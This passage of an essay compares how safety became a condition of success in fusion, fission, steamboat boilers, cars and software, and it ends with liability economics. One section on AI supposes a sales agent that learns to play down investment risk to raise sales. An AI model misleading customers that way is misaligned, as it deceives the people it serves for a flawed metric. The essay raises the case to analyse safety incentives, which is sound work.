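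If confinement in the 15 keV plasma became ten times worse, each cubic metre would lose heat at 3.6 megawatts while the helium nuclei supplied only a tenth of that. As the plasma cooled, the fuel nuclei would fuse less often. At half the temperature, they would fuse at roughly a quarter of the rate, so the heating would fall further. The chamber also holds so little fuel that, at full power, this plasma would use up its tritium in a little over a minute if nobody added more.

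Laser fusion is an even clearer example, because the fuel flies apart at the end of every shot, and this ends the reaction. Kim Budil, who directs the Livermore laboratory, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* that exploding is a plasma's natural state and that everything about fusion works against it.

When confinement fails in a fusion reactor, the machine stops working and the source of energy for a larger accident disappears. This coupling between safety and function is more helpful than a dike's.

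### Disruptions

A failure of confinement can still be violent. In a disruption, the plasma in a tokamak becomes unstable and loses its heat and electric current to the surrounding structure within a few thousandths of a second. If this happened to 800 cubic metres of plasma at 15 keV, the walls would absorb about 580 megajoules, roughly the energy in 140 kilograms of TNT. The collapsing current would also exert very large forces on the metal.

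Most of the harm from a disruption falls on the machine's owner. Neutrons make the structure of a working fusion plant so radioactive that only robots can repair it, and a damaged wall could cause a very long shutdown. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to prevent disruptions. *HL-3 Research Towards High-Performance Plasma and Power Exhaust Solution* reports that AI-enabled control systems avoided 95.5% of them on the Chinese tokamak HL-3. Other designers avoid disruptions by choosing a stellarator, such as Wendelstein 7-X, which confines the plasma with specially shaped magnets and needs no large current through it.

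Damage to the machine and danger to the public aren't entirely separate. Zweben spent his career on tokamaks and now thinks a practical fusion plant will almost certainly never exist. He warns that a large disruption in ITER might cause a coolant leak and a steam explosion. Stopping the reaction would not protect the public if the accident also broke open the vessel and released radioactive material already inside.

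### Tritium and radioactive walls

Fusion's real dangers to the public come from its radioactive material. Tritium poses little radiation hazard outside the body, but it can replace ordinary hydrogen in water, which people can then drink or breathe in. The neutrons that carry most of the energy a power plant would sell also make its walls radioactive. A plant that runs better therefore produces more radioactive metal, along with dust that an accident might release.

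Michael Ford of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory calculates in Issues in Science and Technology (2024) that a large fusion plant would burn more than 50 kilograms of tritium a year. It would hold much less than that at any one time, since it would make and recycle tritium as it ran. Japan's release of water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant has provoked protests at home and abroad, though it will put a total of 2.2 grams of tritium into the sea over 20 to 30 years. Ford thinks fusion is considerably less dangerous than fission, but he warns researchers and companies against understating the risk.

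Containing tritium is only weakly linked to producing power. Tritium costs around $30,000 a gram, so an owner has some reason not to lose it. But a plant that leaked a gram could keep producing electricity at full power, while closing it for a day to find the leak might cost more than $1 million in lost sales. Engineers contain tritium with sealed vessels, filters, ventilation systems and buildings, because a better plasma would not keep it in.

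Regulators in the United States and Britain have drawn roughly this distinction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule published in February, would license fusion plants under the system for radioactive materials, which already covers industrial irradiators, rather than as nuclear reactors. The commission's reasons include that the designs now under development contain no material that could sustain a fission chain reaction, that their fusion reactions stop without intervention, and that they need no active cooling after shutdown to keep the vessel intact.

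Applicants would still have to describe their radioactive materials and show that they can meet the limits on radiation doses. They would also have to calculate the largest dose an accident could give someone off the site. If it could exceed 10 millisieverts, about three years of natural background radiation, they would need an emergency plan to protect the public. The commission expects lower doses from credible accidents, but Zweben argues that any tokamak power plant would need a plan to evacuate the public because it would hold at least a few kilograms of tritium and radioactive dust. Companies have told the commission to expect between half a kilogram and one kilogram. Nobody can settle this in general for plants that don't exist yet, so the rule sensibly makes each applicant do the calculation.

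Fusion developers had lobbied for the materials approach, according to Power Magazine, presumably because reactor licensing is much more demanding. The Clean Air Task Force doesn't expect the final rule until 2027. State agencies will probably license many of the plants. In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 took fusion plants out of the licensing system for nuclear sites. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators oversee them instead, as they do other users of radioactive material. Both countries have accepted that fusion's physics justifies lighter rules, but they still regulate the tritium.

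Russell's comparison therefore treats two kinds of work as one. Confinement is inseparable from fusion research, as he said, but researchers pursue it to make the machine perform. Containment protects the public, but a plant can generate power even if its containment is poor, and regulators require it for a licence. Russell needed an example of researchers making safety part of success because they saw that it belonged there, and fusion isn't a clear example.

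### Fission and the Chernobyl design

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators of fission reactors, which split heavy nuclei, need active control to keep the reaction steady and may also need it to stop the reaction. With a fusion plasma, operators need active control only to keep the reaction steady.

Fission fuel remains dangerous even after a successful shutdown, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat. A reactor that normally generates 3,200 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after the chain reaction ends, and about 14 megawatts after a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three of them melted down. Fusion plants also produce some heat after shutdown, from their radioactive walls,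 but the commission does not expect them to need emergency cooling systems for it.

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, could produce power well but were unsafe. They were RBMKs, a large type of reactor that ran on cheap low-enriched uranium and that operators could refuel without shutting down. Water flowed through tubes in a block of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium, while the water carried away heat and absorbed some of the neutrons. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil more water. In most other power reactors, water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the chain reaction.

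The emergency system also had a fault. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, but the rods had graphite sections below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. Soviet engineers had observed this effect during tests at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983 but did not correct it at Chernobyl.

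Reactor 4 began supplying electricity that December and did so for more than two years. On 26 April 1986, its operators were testing whether the turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had dropped too low, and they had withdrawn most of the control rods to bring it back up. When they pressed the emergency button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no full containment building around it. Two workers died that night, and 28 other people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Many more people were exposed to the fallout.

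The Chernobyl explosion stopped the reactor from working, so safety and function failed together, as they do when a dike bursts, but this did not protect the people nearby. Before the explosion, the reactor generated electricity even while it was dangerous, so its owners could not tell from its output that anything was wrong. The plant's three other reactors later went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000.

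Engineers made the remaining RBMKs less dangerous by fitting extra absorbers and better control rods and using more highly enriched fuel, which made the reaction less sensitive to steam. These changes cost money and did not increase power output, so somebody had to require them. Designers can also get some of fusion's automatic protection by starting with a reactor whose chain reaction fades when it loses water, as many did. But they have to find a design in which the physics works that way. A government can require a plant to install a containment building, but it can't make a tritium leak cool the plasma by requiring it.

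### Which AI failures would stop the machine

The nearest thing in AI to a loss of confinement is unreliability. A lawyer can't use a language model for research if it invents court cases, and customers will look for another programming assistant if theirs deletes the wrong files. Developers would work on these failures even if they cared only about sales. Russell's comparison holds up quite well here, because making the system do what its user wants is part of making it work.

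Even here, the link is weaker than in fusion. A plasma cools when control is lost, whether or not anyone notices, but a developer loses a customer over a wrong answer only if the customer finds out. Someone who asks about a rare disease may be pleased with a confident but mistaken answer. So developers have a stronger commercial reason to fix errors that users can recognise than errors that only an expert would catch.

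A fusion reactor stops when it loses control of its plasma, but a model can help someone do harm and keep working. If it gives a user working instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers, it has performed well for that user, and the hospital suffers the damage. Making the model better at programming may also improve the instructions. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or add filters, but these safeguards are more like the barriers that contain a reactor's tritium than the magnetic field that confines its plasma, because the system would still run without them.

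An AI that successfully pursues a wrong goal is closer to the RBMK. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to increase sales of a savings product, and the agent learns that customers buy more when it plays down the risk of losing their money. Sales rise, so by the company's measure the agent is working better. A wrong goal doesn't make the agent less capable, and if the developers make it more capable without changing the goal, it will mislead more customers.

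## Steam boilers, cars and software: safety added to products that already sold

High-pressure steam engines did their job well until they exploded, as did the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. American cars of the 1950s drove well but were dangerous in a crash, and a program with a security hole usually keeps running while an attacker exploits it. Customers kept buying these engines, cars and programs, and the makers took the sales as a sign that their products worked.

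### Why steam boilers burst

James Watt, whose engines powered many British factories in the late eighteenth century, limited the steam pressure in them to about 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but he thought the danger of an explosion unacceptable. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. American steamboat owners eagerly adopted them. Nancy Leveson (1992) used this history to warn her fellow computer scientists in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. In the 2021 reprint in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, she quotes an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

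A boiler's shell has to hold in the steam. In a long cylinder, the stress in the plates is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A typical boiler on the Mississippi was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At a steam pressure of 110 psi, the stress in the shell is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 psi, so the boiler seems to have a factor of safety above 5. But rivet holes could remove nearly half the strength of a joint, and corrosion could halve the thickness of a plate. Together they would cut the factor to about 1.5. If the water then ran low, the fire would heat bare metal until it softened. The pressure kept the water liquid at about 170°C, so when the shell tore, about a seventh of the water turned to steam almost at once and expanded more than a thousandfold.

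Few owners or crews understood this. Engineers fitted safety valves, which let out steam when the pressure got too high, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Operators who wanted more power found ways around them. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, some British operators weighed the valves down with bricks, and one factory left a 12-year-old boy in charge of its boilers.

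In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work, which historians regard as the first scientific research to receive a federal grant. Between 1831 and 1836 Alexander Dallas Bache and his team ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

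Bache's team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into a hot, nearly dry boiler, the further the pressure fell, which contradicted the theory that cold water entering such a boiler flashed into steam and burst it. A boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure, they found, and a safety valve could not prevent such an explosion, because a weakened plate might give way at the boiler's normal pressure.

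The results spread slowly. The report had a print run of only 500 copies, and members of Congress were still arguing about the causes of explosions ten years later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts from it in another report, with a print run of 10,000.

### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety law that summer. The law had judges appoint inspectors, who were to examine a boat "when called upon" and give its owner a certificate, but it set no standard for boilers. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, the inspector's only income from the work, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

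According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the 1852 law. This time Congress denied papers to any passenger steamer that did not comply. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that failed the test leaked or split instead of exploding. A new boiler of the size in the example could work at 110 psi at most, after a test at 165. The boat also had to keep its boilers supplied with water while it was stopped. The pumps had usually run off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, and most explosions had happened at or near a dock.

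The 1852 law made safety a condition of success for passenger boats, because an owner could no longer make up for a weak boiler with a faster boat. The yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers give these averages:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
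| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of steamboat boiler explosions had fallen by four-fifths before the 1852 law took effect. It also fell sharply around 1838. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for the existing trend, they found no effect of the 1838 law but a clear effect of the 1852 law. They calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, boats would have had more than four times as many explosions per mile as they actually had in 1853, but only about 1.7 times as many in 1860.

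An owner whose boiler exploded lost his boat, so he had some reason to want a sound boiler even before the law. This link between safety and function probably contributed to the early decline, along with better pumps, gauges and iron, but the link was evidently too weak to do what a pressure test did. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, though the research had been available for years before the sudden drop.

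The law could not stop every owner from taking risks. The Sultana could legally carry 376 passengers, but in April 1865 it left Vicksburg with probably more than 2,000 people on board, most of them released prisoners of war. Its captain, a part-owner, earned $5 for each soldier and $10 for each officer. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that workmen had just replaced a bulging piece of the boiler with a thinner one. The boiler exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people probably died.

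### British insurers and the American boiler code

The 1852 law did not cover factories or locomotives. Britain regulated passenger ships and trains but also left factory boilers unregulated. Bartrip counts 209 recorded deaths from explosions in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Part of the increase came from better records and the growing number of boilers. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers and advised on repairs. He hoped to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

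Commercial insurers followed in 1859, offering compensation as well as inspection. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has a reason to look for corroded plates. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that careful inspection reduced American insurers' losses and warns that spending less on it could increase them. But British insurers could not shut down a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew its policy, and some owners then carried on uninsured. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's boilers, at most a fifth of the total, and the owners who signed up may already have been the careful ones.

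Parliament finally passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, but it provided only for official inquiries after explosions. Deaths had already begun to fall. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 31 a year from 1882 to 1885, although the number of boilers had grown. Bartrip mentions stronger steel, better construction, private inspection and employers' new liability for injuries as possible reasons, but does not say how much each contributed.

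In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes the difference to Britain's enforcement of high standards, but Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901, after much of the improvement had occurred. The British record is therefore better evidence for private inspection and improved engineering than for regulation.

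American factories had insurers too, but far more boiler explosions. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881, reports 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the previous year. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s. Typical boiler pressures rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. In March 1905, a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the roof, and the building's collapse and the fire killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect.

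Massachusetts soon adopted strict rules, and ASME issued a national code in 1914. The code limited working pressures and set requirements for details such as the spacing of rivets and the capacity of relief valves. Some manufacturers and railway managers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer called it propaganda for state control. ASME reports that 49 American states and every Canadian province have since made parts of the code law. As with beams, engineers write the standard, and the law requires owners to meet it even when a less safe boiler would give them more power.

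Thomson shows boiler explosions in the United States falling almost to zero by about 1970, though power stations now use steam at around 2,400 psi, compared with 150 psi or less in the nineteenth century. According to figures quoted by the insurer Zurich, boilers killed 63 people in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2002, about six a year, and other pressure vessels killed 64.

Repairs to steam vessels still need later inspection. In 2017 a steam vessel exploded at a box factory in St Louis and killed a worker there and three people at a neighbouring business. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a repair in 2012 had left damaged metal in place. According to the board's *Status Change Summary*, new rules for inspecting such repairs took effect in January 2025.

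### Cars before and after the 1966 law

Around 1850, boiler explosions on western steamboats killed about one person for every ten million miles that people travelled. American cars had about the same death rate per mile driven in the mid-1940s. Drivers accepted this risk, as steamboat passengers had, and carmakers competed on style and power.

Carmakers sold many safety features as options. In 1956 Ford advertised a package that included seat belts and a padded dashboard at extra cost. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, though one year's sales are weak evidence for that. Selling safety as an option let each buyer decide how much weight to give it against price and other features. But buyers also made that choice for passengers, later owners and people in the street.

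In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes less deadly and had chosen not to. While officials campaigned for more careful driving, Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people in a car hit its interior. For example, a rigid steering column could ram into the driver's chest, however the crash had started. He also said that the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair made drivers lose control. This was his most famous example but one of his weaker ones, because government tests in 1972 found that the car handled about as well as similar models.

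General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law without any votes against it in either house. The Act let the government set minimum standards for new cars and require manufacturers to tell owners about dangerous defects. The first standards for new cars took effect in January 1968 and required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. An American carmaker certifies its own cars, whereas a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. The car regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall.

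Langlois and colleagues include National Safety Council figures on car deaths. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 5.5 in 1967, so most of the improvement came before federal standards, as it had with steamboats. But the rate fell by less than 1% a year between 1957 and 1967, then by about 5% a year over the next decade, to 3.35. Not all of that faster decline was due to better cars, since Congress imposed a national 55 mph speed limit in 1974 and the country was building safer roads. By 2024 the rate was about 1.2, though roughly 39,000 people died that year.

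Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, tried to isolate the contribution of the cars by using crash data to estimate how many more people would have died without each safety feature. In 2015 he estimated that the features had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Fewer of those lives would have been saved because of the law, since manufacturers introduced some of the features voluntarily.

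Seat belts also show that a safety feature achieves little if people don't use it. For 1974 models, the government pushed carmakers into fitting a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Like the dead man's handle on a train, it let the machine run only when a safety condition was met. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned regulators from requiring it that same year. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. State laws that fined people for not wearing belts lasted, and around nine in ten Americans now wear them.

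### Crash ratings

A minimum standard doesn't reward carmakers for exceeding it. In 1979 NHTSA began crashing cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five more than the standard required, and publishing the results. It later converted the results into star ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, added a harder test in 1995 in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. The European programme Euro NCAP followed in 1997. A Volvo earned four stars for occupant protection in the European tests within months of manufacturers complaining that no car could.

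Crash-test ratings make carmakers compete on safety, while legal standards still set a minimum. The ratings also seem to reflect real differences in risk. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its 1995 test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing cars so that only the driver's-side edge of the front struck the barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and ratings improved. IIHS then took seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned a good rating and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating there. The institute soon added a passenger-side rating, and carmakers started to strengthen that side.

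### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, made a similar argument about cars in 1975. He reasoned that drivers will take more risks if a crash is less likely to kill them. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what death rates would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the new safety standards. Engineering studies implied that actual deaths should have been about 20% below his prediction, but he found no overall reduction. Fewer occupants but more pedestrians had died than he predicted.

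Suppose safer cars cut an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, occupants previously made up four-fifths of all deaths, and drivers respond by having a fraction *a* more crashes. Total deaths are then

0.8 × 0.8(1 + a) + 0.2(1 + a) = 0.84(1 + a)

times what they were. For the total to stay the same, drivers must have about 19% more crashes. Occupant deaths would fall by 5%, and pedestrian deaths would rise by 19%. Peltzman's theory can therefore be tested on pedestrians, who face any extra recklessness without the protection.

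Leon Robertson compared cars from before and after the standards in crashes from 1975 to 1978. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years, and he found no sign that the newer cars killed more pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984) found evidence of riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than the protection the standards gave. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied seat belt laws across the American states. They concluded that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA assumed, but found no significant evidence that wearing one made people drive less carefully.

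Drivers seem to respond more to safety features they can feel, such as anti-lock brakes, than to ones they can't, such as collapsible steering columns. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. Peltzman was right that people may adjust to protection, but the later studies don't support his claim that this adjustment cancelled out all the benefit.

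Pedestrian safety is still mostly an addition to American cars that already sell. Pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,000 a year in the early 2020s, while buyers moved to taller vehicles. IIHS found in 2023 that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping fronts. A tall truck can still earn top marks for protecting its occupants. Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since 1997, but NHTSA did not propose a standard for protecting pedestrians' heads until September 2024.

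### Leveson's comparison of boilers with software

When Leveson wrote about boilers in 1992, engineers were beginning to let computers control dangerous machines. She saw that computers, like steam engines, were becoming powerful faster than people learned to understand them. Steam engines had improved faster than the boilers that fed them, and computer hardware was improving faster than anyone's ability to write reliable programs. Boiler owners had blamed operators for explosions, and companies were now blaming pilots and plant staff who had to work with confusing displays.

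Her clearest example is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Earlier machines of its type had hardware that physically prevented overdoses. The Therac-25's designers left this hardware out because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, and the manufacturer eventually added hardware protection.

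Leveson accepted the use of computers in dangerous work. She praised a Canadian utility whose program for shutting down a nuclear power plant had only about 6,000 lines, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A British system under review at the time had about 100,000 lines and combined emergency shutdown with ordinary control. She also warned against treating reliability as safety, since a machine with a dangerous design can cause harm without ever breaking down. Like Hansson, she wanted engineers to remove hazards at the source where they could, before relying on devices such as smoke detectors and sprinklers.

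The comparison is weakest on testing. If a boiler holds at 165 psi, an inspector has good reason to expect it to hold at 110, because the lower pressure strains every plate less. Software has no equivalent of a higher pressure. A program may handle a million difficult inputs correctly and fail on an easy one that nobody tried. Attackers also search for such inputs, a problem that steam pressure doesn't pose.

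### Release first, patch later

Most software companies sell the program first and correct security flaws when somebody finds them. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that this was rational. The first popular product attracts users and other developers, who then find it hard to leave, so a delay can cost the company more than a flaw. Sending out a patch is also cheap. Much of the harm from an attack falls on customers, whose licences usually limit what they can claim, or on strangers whose computers the attacker reaches next.

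In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but the worm could still infect servers whose owners had not installed it. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The company stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers learned about security and searched their code for flaws.

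A year later the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months before. In 2004 the company made a set of security steps compulsory for its major products. Developers had to work out in advance how someone might attack their design, and a final security review could delay a release. These steps came close to making security a requirement for a finished product, but only for flaws that the reviewers knew how to look for.

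Bill Gates's 2002 instruction to Microsoft employees to put security first only partly lasted. In 2023 hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into government email accounts that Microsoft hosted. A US review board concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors had let them in and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, then told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had. Such a rule apparently needs renewing because it depends on managers resisting commercial pressure.

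In April 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries began a campaign for software that is "secure by design". They asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to install patches and change unsafe settings. In May 2024, 68 companies pledged to work toward goals such as getting rid of default passwords and reducing whole classes of flaws. The pledge is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would make part of security a legal condition of sale. From December 2027, it is due to bar companies from selling most products with digital components if they contain known flaws that attackers can exploit.

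### Memory-safe languages

Programmers can also prevent some flaws from getting into the product. A program stores its data in places in the computer's memory. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of what each place is being used for. If a program sets aside room for 16 characters and copies in 20 without checking, the last four overwrite whatever comes next. An attacker who chooses those four characters may be able to take control. A program can also keep using a piece of memory after giving it up, when something else may be stored there.

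Memory-safety mistakes sometimes crash the program, so safety and function are partly linked. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* attributes millions of crashes that users noticed to these mistakes, along with more than 60% of severe security flaws in Android, according to 2021 figures. But a skilled attacker tries to exploit such a mistake without causing a crash, so that the user notices nothing.

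Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. Before a program can run, a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. The Rust compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after its owner has given it up. Rust also stops a running program if it tries to access data past the end of a list. Safety is therefore a condition of success for this class of flaw, because much of the unsafe code never becomes a working program, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

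Google began to write new parts of Android in Rust while leaving most of the old code in place. Changing only the new code can still prevent many flaws, because new code tends to contain the most, and programmers find and fix many of them as it ages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Over the same period, their share of all Android security flaws fell from 76% to 24%. In 2025 that share dropped below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

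Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the languages directly. Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release. He puts the improvement at more than a thousandfold. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it, and a rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. But even with 50 undiscovered flaws, it would have about a hundred times fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

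At Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Earlier protections had usually slowed down the software or the people writing it. Rust was safer and also did better on the developers' own measures, so even a manager with little interest in security had a reason to choose it. Google (2025) also used Rust for the feature that lets Android phones exchange files with Apple devices.

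The one flaw shows why Google kept its other defences. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. The flaw would have let a program write past the end of its memory. Rust did not prevent the mistake, but Android leaves guarded gaps around large blocks of memory, which turned the overflow into a crash that an attacker could not exploit. These gaps are barriers of the kind Hansson recommends.

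Rust does not prevent many other flaws. A program can handle its memory perfectly and still give a patient's records to anyone who types the right web address. Most of the world's older C and C++ code is also still in use. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that the most serious flaw fixed that month could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. Google had a patch ready, but the phones had been on sale and working by every ordinary measure before it arrived.

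## What moved safety into the success criterion

After 1852, an American steamboat could not legally carry passengers if its boiler failed a pressure test, however fast the boat was. A phone can still go on sale with security flaws that nobody has found. At least eight causes might explain why some fields came to reject unsafe products while others sell them and repair them later. The flaw that makes a product unsafe may also stop it from working. The harm may be easy to see and to trace to a maker, or the victims may be the people who buy the product. Engineers may have a theory that lets them calculate safety in advance. Makers may have to pay for harm, directly or through insurance. A regulator may have the power to keep a product off the market, or the law may let only licensed people design it. A disaster may overcome political resistance to new rules.

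### Who bears the cost

Economists call a cost external when it falls on somebody who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a stronger boiler costs a steamboat owner an extra $500 and prevents, on average, $900 of damage over its life, $300 to the owner's boat and $600 to passengers and crew. The owner does better with the weak boiler, although everyone together would be $400 better off with the strong one.

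Coupling reduces this problem because the owner loses the machine when it becomes dangerous. How much it helps depends on the owner's share of the damage. In the boiler example, that share would have to rise from $300 to more than $500 before the stronger boiler was in his own financial interest.

Prices can have the same effect if the victims are customers. Customers who knew a product's risks perfectly would pay less for a dangerous one, so its maker would have the right incentive to improve it even if nobody could sue (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008). But customers seldom know that much. Most home buyers cannot tell how well a house is built or how it would stand up to an earthquake (Ben-Shahar and Logue, *Outsourcing Regulation*, 2012). *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a shield that keeps a lawnmower from throwing stones.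 If buyers don't understand what the shield is for, they won't pay extra for it.

Prices do even less to protect third parties. When an oil spill ruins a fishery, the fishermen cannot punish the oil company by buying elsewhere, because they were never its customers.

Customers, courts and legislators can respond only to harm they notice and can trace to someone. When a boiler exploded, everyone knew whose it was. Car crashes were just as visible, but until Nader's campaign most people blamed the drivers. Computer break-ins are often neither visible nor traceable, because companies have had good reasons to keep them quiet.

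A theory of safety lets people object before anyone has been hurt. For example, an engineer who can calculate the stress in a beam can reject the drawing. An official can enforce a limit only if somebody can measure or calculate whether a product meets it.

### When liability works less well than rules

If makers have to pay for the harm they do, the cost stops being external. Why, then, would anyone need rules set in advance? Shavell answered in two papers that he published in 1984. He supposes that a company spends x on care and that p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

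x + p(x)h

A company that faces only liability minimises something else, as Shavell (1983) shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that the victims sue, and y is the value of everything the company owns, which is the most it can pay. The company takes too little care unless q is 1 and y is at least h.

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would do $100 million of harm. A safety system costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly probability of an explosion from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $500,000 of harm a year on average, so the company ought to install it. But the company owns only $50 million, and there is an even chance that the victims will never sue, perhaps because they cannot prove where the poison came from. An explosion would therefore cost the company $25 million in damages on average,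 and the safety system would save it only $125,000 a year, so it doesn't install the system. If the company had only limited assets or only a chance of escaping a lawsuit, but not both, the system would save it $250,000 a year and it would install it.

Courts can try to make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying damages by 1/q. In this example they would double the award to $200 million, but the company could still pay only the $50 million it has.

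A rule requiring the safety system is effective regardless of what the company owns or whether anyone sues, but the regulator may not know enough to set the right standard for each site. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average harm but not the harm at each site, so it has to set one standard for all sites. At a remote plant, where an explosion would do only $20 million of harm, the required system prevents $100,000 of harm a year on average and costs twice that. At a plant next to a school, the same system may provide far too little protection.

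Shavell's companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), lists four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better. Regulation has the advantage when harm can exceed the maker's assets, when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is hard to trace or thinly spread, and when regulators know at least as much about the danger as the companies do. The fourth factor, administrative cost, tends to favor liability, because courts have to act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to be paid every year. Even so, Polinsky and Shavell report that for each dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

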